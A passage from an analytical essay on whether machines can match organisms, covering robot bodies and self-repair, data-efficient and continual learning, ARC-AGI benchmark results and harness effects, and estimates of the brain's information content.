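| Frame | Bone has a fine structure that resists the spread of cracks | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its weight and about ten times as strong |
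| Actuation | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much turning force per kilogram as a motor without gears | Motors can deliver at least ten times as much power per kilogram and waste much less energy |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, while a robot has a handful of sensors | Strain gauges can detect much smaller deformations |
| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections than brain-like chips | Signals travel with at least 1,000 times less delay |

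Animals get so much energy from fat partly because their cells convert about 70% of it into ATP, while an engine turns only about 25% of its fuel into movement. But much of this advantage is then lost in the muscles, which are only about 30% efficient, while electric motors can exceed 90%. With the right gears and springs, motors can also match muscle in turning force.

Efficient parts don't guarantee an efficient robot, though. According to *Minimally Actuated Walking*, the motors in Honda's humanoid robot Asimo were at least three to five times as efficient as mammalian muscle, but Asimo could still use more than ten times as much energy as a person to move the same weight over the same distance. In *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research*, robotic rats used 13.4 watts on average, almost twice the output of a real rat running as hard as it could, and they moved more slowly.

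Some machines avoid this waste by doing only one thing. A robot called Ranger walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single battery charge, using half as much energy as a walking person per unit of weight and distance. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it.

HAMR-Jr, a robot that fits on a penny, shows the same trade-off between speed and versatility. According to CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* (2024), it can sprint like a cheetah, presumably relative to its size, but is much worse at moving sideways or over bumps. A cockroach can run over tiles and gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks.

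To explore whether better parts would close the gap, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg with the best biological or engineered part in every subsystem, such as a carbon-fibre skeleton, muscles, body fat and electronic wiring. They suspect that engineers still couldn't make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where the frame never breaks and the computer has exact data on the state of everything.

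They conclude that the main problem is integration, or making the parts work well together. They give four reasons why it is hard:

- Engineers have no good overall measures of qualities such as agility.
- Improving one part can make another perform worse.
- Combined parts can behave in ways that nobody would expect from testing them separately.
- There are far too many possible combinations to try them all.

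To illustrate the last of these, a robot with 20 design choices and ten options for each would have 10²⁰ possible designs.

This conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on elimination. The cyborg is imaginary, and the comparison could have missed an important property of the parts. In his own commentary, *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden (2024) accepts one exception, which is that fat alone can explain why animals go farther without refuelling, though that advantage disappears if there are petrol stations or electrical sockets on the way.

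Brain size doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. Burden describes a parasitic wasp that loses more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures. With fewer than 400 left, it can still fly and find hosts for its eggs. This suggests that a well-designed body can make control much easier.

These findings support Denton's description of organisms but not his conclusion. Burden and colleagues also think that an animal's advantage comes from the whole rather than from its individual parts, yet they expect legged robots to outrun animals one day. Evolution has had between a thousand and ten million times as many generations as engineers have. But engineers can transfer an improvement from one robot to any other, whereas a cockroach can't pass its adaptations to a cheetah.

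They recommend building robots from units that each combine several functions, as muscles do. A muscle moves a limb, releases energy from fuel and contains nerve endings that sense stretch. One co-author, Kaushik Jayaram, has built a small robot whose legs each have their own motor, sensors and control circuit.

### Endurance, dexterity and repair

Robots have improved since that comparison, but unevenly. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and only six finished. The fastest robot took about two hours and forty minutes and needed three battery changes, while the winning man took just over an hour. Speed on a prepared road is likely to improve sooner than the ability to cross mud, rubble and undergrowth, so faster race times alone wouldn't show that robots had caught up with animals.

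Malzahn, Kashiri and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Mechatronics and Biomechanics Towards Efficient Robot Actuation*, wrote that untethered robots ran for a few hours at most without recharging, while animals could last for days. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated robots changing their own batteries, a partial solution that works well in a warehouse but not in a forest.

Robots have also become more dexterous. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* attributes much of human versatility to the body's many joints, which let a person carry a full cup through a narrow space in several ways. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso drinks for most of a day and that another had folded unfamiliar laundry for two hours. These were the company's own demonstrations and cover only a small part of what human hands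 can do, but they show that robots no longer need every movement programmed in advance.

Self-repair has made less progress, partly because the word covers several different abilities. Some robots can model their own bodies, notice that a leg no longer works and find another way to walk, but they don't repair the leg. Bongard and Levin also describe a study in which a soft robot recovered from damage faster by changing its shape than by learning a new way to move.

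Replacing a broken part is closer to what organisms do. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University demonstrated robots made from bars with magnetic ends. The robots could crawl, join together and take in more bars. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up a bar, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. But the robots couldn't make the bars, so they depended on a supply of finished parts.

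Bone repairs a fracture with material that the body makes from food, and it slowly becomes stronger where it regularly carries more load. A titanium strut may be stronger to begin with, but it can't do either. This may hardly matter in a factory, where a technician can replace the strut in an hour, but it would matter much more on a long space mission.

### Are organisms a kind of machine?

Bongard and Levin reject the question of whether living things are machines if "machine" means something like a clock or a steam engine. They agree with Denton that organisms have remarkable properties as wholes, but argue that most of the usual contrasts between organisms and machines describe past machines, not limits on all possible machines.

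Neural networks can surprise their makers, and engineers have used evolutionary algorithms to design jet engines and robots. These cases don't fit the common view that machines are predictable and designed, while organisms are unpredictable and evolved. Nicholson has also argued that people can stop a machine, take it apart, repair it and put it back together. Bongard and Levin reply that this is becoming less true of modern technology, which often works only as part of a much larger system.

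Flatworms are also evidence against the claim that organisms have nothing like the separation between hardware and software. Patterns of electrical voltage in cells outside the nervous system guide what a flatworm regrows after an injury. Researchers have altered these patterns so that worms keep regrowing two heads, without changing their DNA. This is rather like editing stored data, although the data is spread across the body and not held in a separate memory.

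Bongard and Levin accept that organisms still differ from machines in one way: their parts pursue goals at every scale and can adapt when conditions change. A tadpole can swim in formation with others while each of its cells keeps its own chemistry stable. Meanwhile, the organs of its face move into the positions they need in a frog, and can do so even from an abnormal starting arrangement. Engineers rarely build machines this way, but Bongard and Levin see no deep reason why they couldn't.

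Their case is weaker where it depends on definitions. They propose calling something a machine if it increases an agent's power to change the world, has parts far removed from raw materials, and results from design or evolution. Domesticated animals, such as cows, count as machines under this definition. A definition this broad makes it easy to conclude that living things can be machines, but it doesn't show whether engineers could make a cow.

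*Emergent Behavior in Animal-Inspired Robotics* similarly objects that calling organisms machines that nobody has invented yet is an empty claim if no discovery could prove it wrong. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin makes a fair complaint about the other side, that many people who deny that living things are machines never say which machines they mean.

A more useful question is which abilities engineers can reproduce, and in what material. *The Hidden Charm of Life* accepts that machines generally lack metabolism, reproduction and evolution, but suggests that robotics and AI might produce something lifelike before biologists build a cell from scratch. Robots made of living cells are already hard to classify as either machines or organisms, though their abilities come from biology.

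### Does intelligence need a self-repairing body?

Even if machines never matched organisms in these bodily abilities, Denton would still need his third step, from the body to the mind. Among animals, these abilities aren't very closely tied to mental ability. A flatworm can regrow its head, including its brain, while a person can't regrow an arm and replaces few, if any, of the neurons lost to a stroke.

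Computers have become much more capable without gaining the ability to heal or reproduce. In 2002 Dembski wrote that he had not seen evolutionary programs or neural networks understand language better than a three-year-old. Language models now answer difficult questions and write working programs, but technicians still have to replace the chips they run on when those chips fail. The models improved through better training, more data and more computing power.

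Dembski would probably reply that these systems only imitate intelligence, because he thinks understanding requires a conscious person whom no physical process can explain. But that argument is about consciousness, and it would apply equally to a robot that could heal and reproduce.

A better defence of Denton is that a brain learns by changing its own structure, so some kinds of learning might depend on living tissue's ability to rebuild itself. For this defence to hold, people and machines would have to differ in how well they learn, not just in how they are made.

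Self-repair and reproduction also have drawbacks. As Burden and colleagues point out, an animal has to grow from a single cell and carry everything it needs to repair itself and reproduce. Factories and repair shops can do all of this work for a robot. Machines therefore depend on people for as long as people run the factories, but people can still build more machines.

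## Do people and animals learn more flexibly than AI systems?

People and animals learn throughout their lives, often from little experience, while most AI systems need enormous amounts of data and have fixed weights after training. If this difference limits what machines can do, it supports Denton's view of intelligence better than self-repair or reproduction does.

People and animals do learn more flexibly than AI systems, but their advantage is much larger for some kinds of learning than for others. A child learns to speak from less than a hundred-thousandth of the words that a large language model is trained on, and AI systems don't yet build up skill over a career as a doctor or mechanic does. People's advantage in working out unfamiliar games looked overwhelming in March 2026, but by that autumn it had almost disappeared on the best-known test.

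### Learning from a child's share of words

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a child in a talkative home may have heard 84 million by the age of twelve. Alibaba reports that it trained Qwen 3, a family of open models, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 18 trillion words, which is more than 200,000 times as many as that child would have heard.

Part of this gap exists because Qwen 3 learned things that no twelve-year-old knows. Its training text covers 119 languages and dialects, along with a great deal of mathematics and code. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting each language model's training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Much of that text is transcribed speech and children's books. Many of the test questions are about grammar. For example, a model might have to assign a higher probability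 to "the keys to the cabinet are here" than to "the keys to the cabinet is here".

In 2023 the winning entry's combined score beat those of models trained on trillions of words. It was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them, and the 2024 winner combined this with the usual method of predicting the next word. The organisers also found in 2024 that entries using more computation generally scored higher, so more computation can partly make up for a lack of text. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes over the text, which makes the comparison with children more realistic.

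But these tests mostly cover grammar and simple comprehension, so they don't show that a machine could learn to converse and reason like a twelve-year-old from 100 million words.

The amount of data an AI system needs can fall very quickly in a narrow field such as video games. In 2015 DeepMind's game-playing network had about 38 days of practice on each Atari game, while the human tester it was compared with had about two hours. By 2021 a system called EfficientZero could beat the typical human score on the same kind of games after two hours of play. It learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to plan ahead. It still had to learn each game separately, whereas a person who has played one game usually learns the next one faster.

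### What evolution and the senses add

Zador and colleagues write that a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while language models need practically the whole internet. But the child's brain is already partly organised because, as they also point out, genes lay down its main areas and the overall pattern of connections between them. Before the child learns any particular task, the visual cortex contains cells that detect edges and the auditory cortex contains maps of pitch. Engineers, by contrast, usually start a neural network with random weights.

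Rats are a clear example of how evolution can speed up learning. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Rats that then became ill avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise but not the taste. A rat can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal because its brain is already disposed to associate sickness with taste. The same disposition would slow its learning in a world where lights made animals ill.

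Evolution can't have supplied anything like 18 trillion words of text, because the genome is far too small to hold that much. Evolution seems to provide a good starting structure and good rules for learning rather than stored facts. Zador and colleagues think engineers could do something similar by growing networks from compact sets of rules, and they list this as a goal for five to ten years from now.

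A child also gets a huge amount of information through the senses. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. He later assumed a rate a tenth as high, which gives about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the size of Qwen 3's training text at three bytes per token.

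Children learn less by looking than the raw volume of visual data suggests, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Blind children learn to speak with fairly modest delays, so sight can't explain most of the gap in language learning between children and AI systems.

To test how much a machine could learn from one child's experience, researchers at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera the child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. When given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It therefore learned some first words without any built-in knowledge of language. However, when entrants in the 2024 BabyLM contest could train on images as well as text, none beat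 the organisers' baseline models.

If evolution counts as part of the child's preparation, we can also ask how quickly a model learns after its training. Google reported in 2024 that it had given Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did worse in the other direction. A trained model can therefore learn from a book's worth of material, but this doesn't change its weights, so it can use what it learned only while the material is in its input.

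### Why new lessons can erase old ones

Changing the weights would make the learning permanent, but it can also destroy what a model already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with just two weights is enough to show how it happens:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Suppose an old task requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, and the network solves it with both weights set to 1. A new task requires an output of 3 when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Only *w*₁ affects the output in the new task, so training raises *w*₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

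The network could have done both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would solve them perfectly. Training missed that solution because it measured errors only on the new task. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in a larger network. They taught it sums that involved adding 1, then sums that involved adding 2, and it soon began getting the first set wrong.

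Brains reduce this interference in several ways. A synapse changes mainly in response to activity in the two neurons it connects, and few neurons are active at once, so one experience alters relatively few synapses. Chemicals such as dopamine also help control when synapses change and by how much. By contrast, ordinary training of an artificial neural network can adjust every weight after each batch of examples.

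Brains also separate fast learning from slow learning. According to the theory that Zador and colleagues describe, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an event after one or a few exposures. It stores each event as a sparse pattern of activity that overlaps little with those for other events. During sleep it replays some of these patterns, and the cortex gradually absorbs what they have in common along with older knowledge. In the two-weight example, this would be like practising both tasks together until the weights reached 3 and −1.

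Henry Molaison's case supports the idea of separate systems. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus to treat epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many old ones and could still improve at tracing a shape in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising.

The brain can also move a skill from one region to another. For example, a reflex that responds within about 10 milliseconds keeps your gaze steady when your head turns. New glasses change how far your eyes need to move, so the cerebellum corrects the reflex over hours or days. The brainstem then takes over the corrected response, freeing the cerebellum to adjust something else.

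People can lose skills too, but not usually after an afternoon of learning something else. Korean children adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight seemed, as adults, unable to tell Korean sentences from sentences in other unfamiliar languages. Years of French had apparently replaced their first language.

### Teaching a model without making it forget

The simplest engineering remedy copies the brain's replay by mixing old examples with new ones. It works well, but it requires storing the old data and using computing power to train on it again.

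Another method protects the weights that old skills depend on. In 2017 DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, in which training tries to minimise:

error on the new task + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

Here *w*ᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty for changing it. The penalty is large for important weights, so training mostly changes the others. But every new skill leaves fewer weights free to change.

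More recent methods limit changes to a small part of the model. In 2025 researchers at Meta taught language models new facts and then checked how well they still answered general questions. The score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% when it changed only a small add-on. It fell by 11% when the researchers used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well in all three cases.

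That is a large improvement, but losing 11% each time would still be serious for a system that learns every day for years. The experiment also tested facts, which are easier to store in separate places than a skill such as judgement.

Companies have mostly avoided the problem by keeping a model's weights fixed after release. Zador and colleagues contrast a doctor, who improves with every patient, with an image classifier that does worse on images from a different hospital's scanner and can't correct itself. A self-driving car that encounters an unfamiliar junction learns from it only after engineers collect data from the whole fleet and release an update.

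Most current systems instead keep new information outside the weights. They can search stored documents, write notes to themselves, or keep a long record of the conversation in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Zador and colleagues say context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to millions, but they regard all these methods as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning".

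Whether that is fair depends on what counts as learning. If a system starts a game without knowing the rules and ends up playing it well, most people would say it has learned something, even if its weights haven't changed. It can also keep notes from one session to the next. But notes work much better for facts and rules than for skills that people find hard to put into words. For example, a factory worker may notice that a machine has started to sound wrong without being able to describe the sound.

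### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has tried to measure how well machines learn without rewarding them for what they already know. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the finer points, his formula is roughly:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

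A task counts towards the average only if the system learns to do it well. A system scores highly if it masters tasks very different from those it has seen before, using little built-in knowledge and little practice. Chess skill alone therefore shows little, because a programmer can produce it with enough built-in rules or practice games. The formula also applies equally to children and models, since it counts a child's inheritance from evolution as well as a model's training text.

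In remarks that The Decoder reported in 2024, Chollet said that intelligence is "precisely to adapt to things you don't expect". He described models such as GPT-4o as systems that memorise millions of patterns, work well on familiar problems and fail on new ones.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. People take about 30 seconds on average. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program searched through huge numbers of possible rules and solved only about 20% of the puzzles.

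A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, takes people about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of how well systems generalise from a few examples to new tasks. By November 2026 the best scores were 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to *Results* from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests.

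### How ARC-AGI-3 tests the unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player isn't told this. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what happens, and then plan a route to the goal. Later levels often add new rules.

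The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they take. Someone who tries every possible move may eventually solve a level, but will use far more actions than someone who works out the rule. Each action is a piece of experience, so the test is quite close to Chollet's definition.

To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public whom it hadn't chosen for their skill at puzzles. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. So when ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. An average person would fail some of them.

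The AI scores rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize reported 0.26% for the leading models in its launch announcement and 0.50% for the best of them in a later revision of its technical paper.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Shared |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Shared |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Shared |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Shared |
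| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own context management |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The November scores probably aren't comparable with 62.7%. The same list shows GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%, close to its result with OpenAI's own context management, so the later models may also have been tested with similar context management.

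### Why the harness matters

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the current state of the game, carries out the model's moves, and controls how much of its own earlier work the model can see. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything it has discovered about the rules has to be in the input for its next move. If the harness leaves this out, the model has to work out the rules again.

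This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises older material when the record gets too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

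ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

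Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 percentage points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

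ARC Prize has good reason to be careful about harnesses, because people can build their own solutions into them. The Decoder describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, most of the intelligence came from the people who built the harness.

OpenAI's context management seems different, since keeping reasoning and summarising a long record would be useful for almost any task. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The 99.9% score is therefore a reasonable measure of what the whole system can do, but only the 62.7% score can be used to judge how much the models themselves improved between March and September. Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but that gap reflects both a better model and a better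 memory.

### What ARC Prize concludes

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even if machines eventually solved the games, but it concludes that Astra has passed human parity on its measure of action efficiency.

In the recordings, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. For one puzzle, it wrote down the lengths of several moving parts and a plan to extend or retract them in order. This looks much more like working out rules than trying moves at random.

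However, counting actions leaves out much of the work. Astra can spend a long time computing between moves, and its 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra also started with knowledge from vast amounts of training data, which Chollet's formula counts as prior knowledge and experience. The test's new games are meant to make that knowledge less useful, but they can't remove it.

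ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC Prize's test follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of real life. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had argued that the games make the same demands as real tasks, including planning and adapting to novelty. Both points can be true, since a real task may require those abilities and others as well.

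In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) was impressed that the system built symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long recommended. He thinks the main question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks where answers are hard to check.

OpenAI's own figures provide some evidence for his caution. Its later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, correctly answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is a strict standard, and people might not meet it either. Still, ordinary office work seems harder for AI than a game designed to be unfamiliar.

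Doing well on one kind of new problem doesn't guarantee doing well on another, either. In November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on the original grid puzzles but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its harness isn't stated, so poor memory may explain part of the difference.

Coping with the unfamiliar also involves recognizing the limits of what you know. Zador and colleagues write that someone who has never done any plumbing knows that they haven't, while a language model can invent an answer with no internal signal that anything is wrong. Their claim about language models seems too strong, because researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could often predict whether they would answer a question correctly, though less reliably on new kinds of question.

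### Where people are still ahead

AI systems have narrowed the gap most in coping with unfamiliar problems, at least on a screen. The best systems now learn small new games in fewer actions than most people. AI has made less progress in handling unfamiliar objects and surfaces, which also takes dexterity.

AI systems that learn language from scratch still use more than 200,000 times as many words as people do. BabyLM suggests that better methods could reduce this gap for grammar, but nobody has shown that a model can acquire a twelve-year-old's general abilities from a twelve-year-old's experience. Because many users share one trained model, the gap matters less in fields with plenty of data than in fields where data is scarce, such as rare diseases or the handling of delicate objects.

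Continual learning is probably the more important of the remaining gaps. A new employee may be slow in the first week and excellent after a year, even if no one wrote down everything that changed. AI systems can keep notes, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much good notes help. But its human testers spent only about ten minutes on each game, so it can't show whether a machine would keep improving at a job for a year.

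## Is the brain too complex for machines to match?

People's remaining lead in learning may come from the brain's structure, which several critics think is too intricate for engineers to match by 2045. An adult brain probably stores far more information than any AI model, and copying one is likely to take decades. But the genetic instructions for growing a brain are fairly short, and engineers have built very capable AI systems without understanding the brain in detail. The brain's complexity is therefore a serious obstacle to copying a particular person's mind, but a much weaker one to building machines that think.

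### Short instructions and large results

A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, which look random and take up about 400 megabytes. Their design complexity, the length of the shortest set of instructions for producing them, is therefore tiny.

AI models also have short recipes, though they need data as well. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, about 600 lines of code that can train a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The weights of the smallest version of GPT-2 take up about 500 megabytes, more than ten thousand times as much space as the code. Training set these weights automatically, using a large collection of text. The code also depends on much longer existing software libraries.

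A brain is more like GPT-2 than pi, since experience and chance help shape it. We therefore need to estimate its design complexity separately from its realised complexity (the information in the finished brain).

### Kurzweil's argument from the genome

Kurzweil estimates the brain's design complexity from human DNA. DNA has four chemical letters, so each one takes 2 bits to record, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them:

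3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million bytes, then reduces it sharply because the genome is full of repetition. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he put the useful information at 23 million bytes, which is less than Microsoft Word takes up.

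By 2010 his estimate was 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which is about a million lines of code. He was answering people who thought software comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines.

Kurzweil seems to be wrong to describe the reduction to 50 million bytes as lossless compression, which would let one recover the whole genome from the smaller file. The repeated stretches of DNA have accumulated many small differences, so the best DNA compression programs still need about 1.6 bits per letter, or 600 million bytes in total.

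But another method gives a figure close to Kurzweil's. In 2014 researchers at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, and 8% of its 750 million bytes is 60 million. His number is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of our DNA matters, though not of the genome's compressed size. Even the whole genome is small by AI standards, since the weights of Qwen 3 32B take up about 85 times as much space.

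### What the genome leaves out

The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010). He objected that the genome contains molecular tools, along with rules that make cells respond to their surroundings, rather than the brain's design. The brain forms as a few hundred billion cells interact, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Myers compared the genome to data and development to the program.

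One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein with 184 amino acids that helps to control how cells multiply. He calculated that Kurzweil's compression would leave about 12 bytes of code for it. But nobody can understand what RHEB does without knowing how it affects several other proteins, and researchers had to discover that by experiment. Myers predicted that in 2020 computers would still be unable to work out all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although AlphaFold 2 learned to predict many proteins' shapes that year.

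The neurologist Steven Novella added, in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that a brain needs input to develop. The visual cortex needs sight, for instance, and the language areas need exposure to language. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown this for vision in kittens in the 1960s. When they kept one eye shut for the first months of a kitten's life, few cells in its visual cortex later responded to that eye, and the kitten could barely see with it.

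Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome. He proposed that engineers study the brain itself. He cited the genome only as a limit on how much information the brain could contain before it interacted with its environment.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the amount of information that starts a process isn't an upper limit on the complexity of what follows. He wrote that we can't learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors.

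Each of them is partly right. If a process follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, its result can't contain much more information than its instructions and starting point, however elaborate it looks. This is true of the digits of pi, and it would be true of cells that interacted only with one another. But a developing brain gets outside input from the egg cell, which supplies machinery that can read DNA, and from the senses, which supply data. The laws of chemistry also drive many processes that a computer would have to simulate.

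The egg's machinery is like the software libraries that nanoGPT needs. Nobody knows how much it would add to the length of the brain's recipe, but the addition may be modest because the genome encodes most of the machinery's proteins. Simulating the chemistry of several hundred billion cells would still take enormous computing power.

The comparison with a processor is fair to a point. The games correspond to what a person learns, which Kurzweil never claimed was in the genome. He expected machines to learn, as children do. Myers's example still shows why a short design isn't enough by itself.

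A larger problem for Kurzweil is that a short program can be very hard to find. A program of 25 million bytes has 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of that length, and almost all of them are useless. The genome argument makes it plausible that people could write down a design for intelligence, but we can't use it to predict when they will discover one.

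### How much an adult brain stores

Estimates of the brain's realised complexity usually start with its synapses. A larger synapse generally passes on a stronger signal, so its size is a form of stored information. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a small piece of rat brain and estimated that they came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Recording one of 26 possibilities takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies this by the estimated number of synapses in a human brain:

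10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 59 terabytes

10¹⁵ synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 590 terabytes

This is an estimate of capacity, and it assumes that synapses throughout the human brain are like those in the rat sample. It also covers only the strength of each connection, not which neurons it joins. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so an uncompressed list of where every synapse leads would need another 450 to 4,500 terabytes. A compressed list could be much shorter, because most connections are local and many follow a pattern.

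| Information | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2010 estimate for the brain's design | 25 megabytes |
| Whole human genome, uncompressed | 750 megabytes |
| Weights of Qwen 3 32B | 64 gigabytes |
| Strengths of all the synapses in a human brain | 59 to 590 terabytes |
| Plain list of where the synapses lead | 450 to 4,500 terabytes |

Kurzweil acknowledges this difference. In his essay for Edge, he estimated that a description of the brain's connections would contain a million times as much information as the genome, or about 23 terabytes. That is probably too low, since it allows fewer than 2 bits for each of the hundred trillion connections he assumed. He argued that the difference arises because the wiring begins with a lot of randomness and then organises itself as a person encounters the world.

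Storing this much data isn't difficult. Twenty 30-terabyte hard drives could hold the synapses' strengths, even at the higher estimate. Getting the data out of a brain is much harder, but an AI system may not need it, because much of what a brain stores concerns one person's body and life.

### How complex is a single neuron?

A count of synapses could understate the brain's complexity if each neuron does complicated work of its own. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested this in a study published in *Neuron* in 2021. They sent random signals to more than a thousand synapses on a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to use the same inputs to predict its firing to the nearest millisecond.

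A good match required a network with five to eight layers, and one successful version had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 artificial neurons. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel that opens fully only if a neurotransmitter arrives when the voltage nearby has already risen. This means neighbouring inputs can strengthen one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

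ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* concludes from this experiment that the complexity of the whole brain "explodes exponentially". But replacing each neuron with a thousand artificial ones multiplies the total by a thousand, from 86 billion to 86 trillion. At the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil's later figures imply, that would delay machines by a little over thirteen years.

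A factor of a thousand may also be too high. The experiment measured how many artificial neurons it takes to copy one simulated cell almost exactly, and intelligence may not require such an exact copy.

### The complexity brake

The best-known argument from complexity is Allen and Greaves's essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT Technology Review published in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks it down into steps, which are roughly these:

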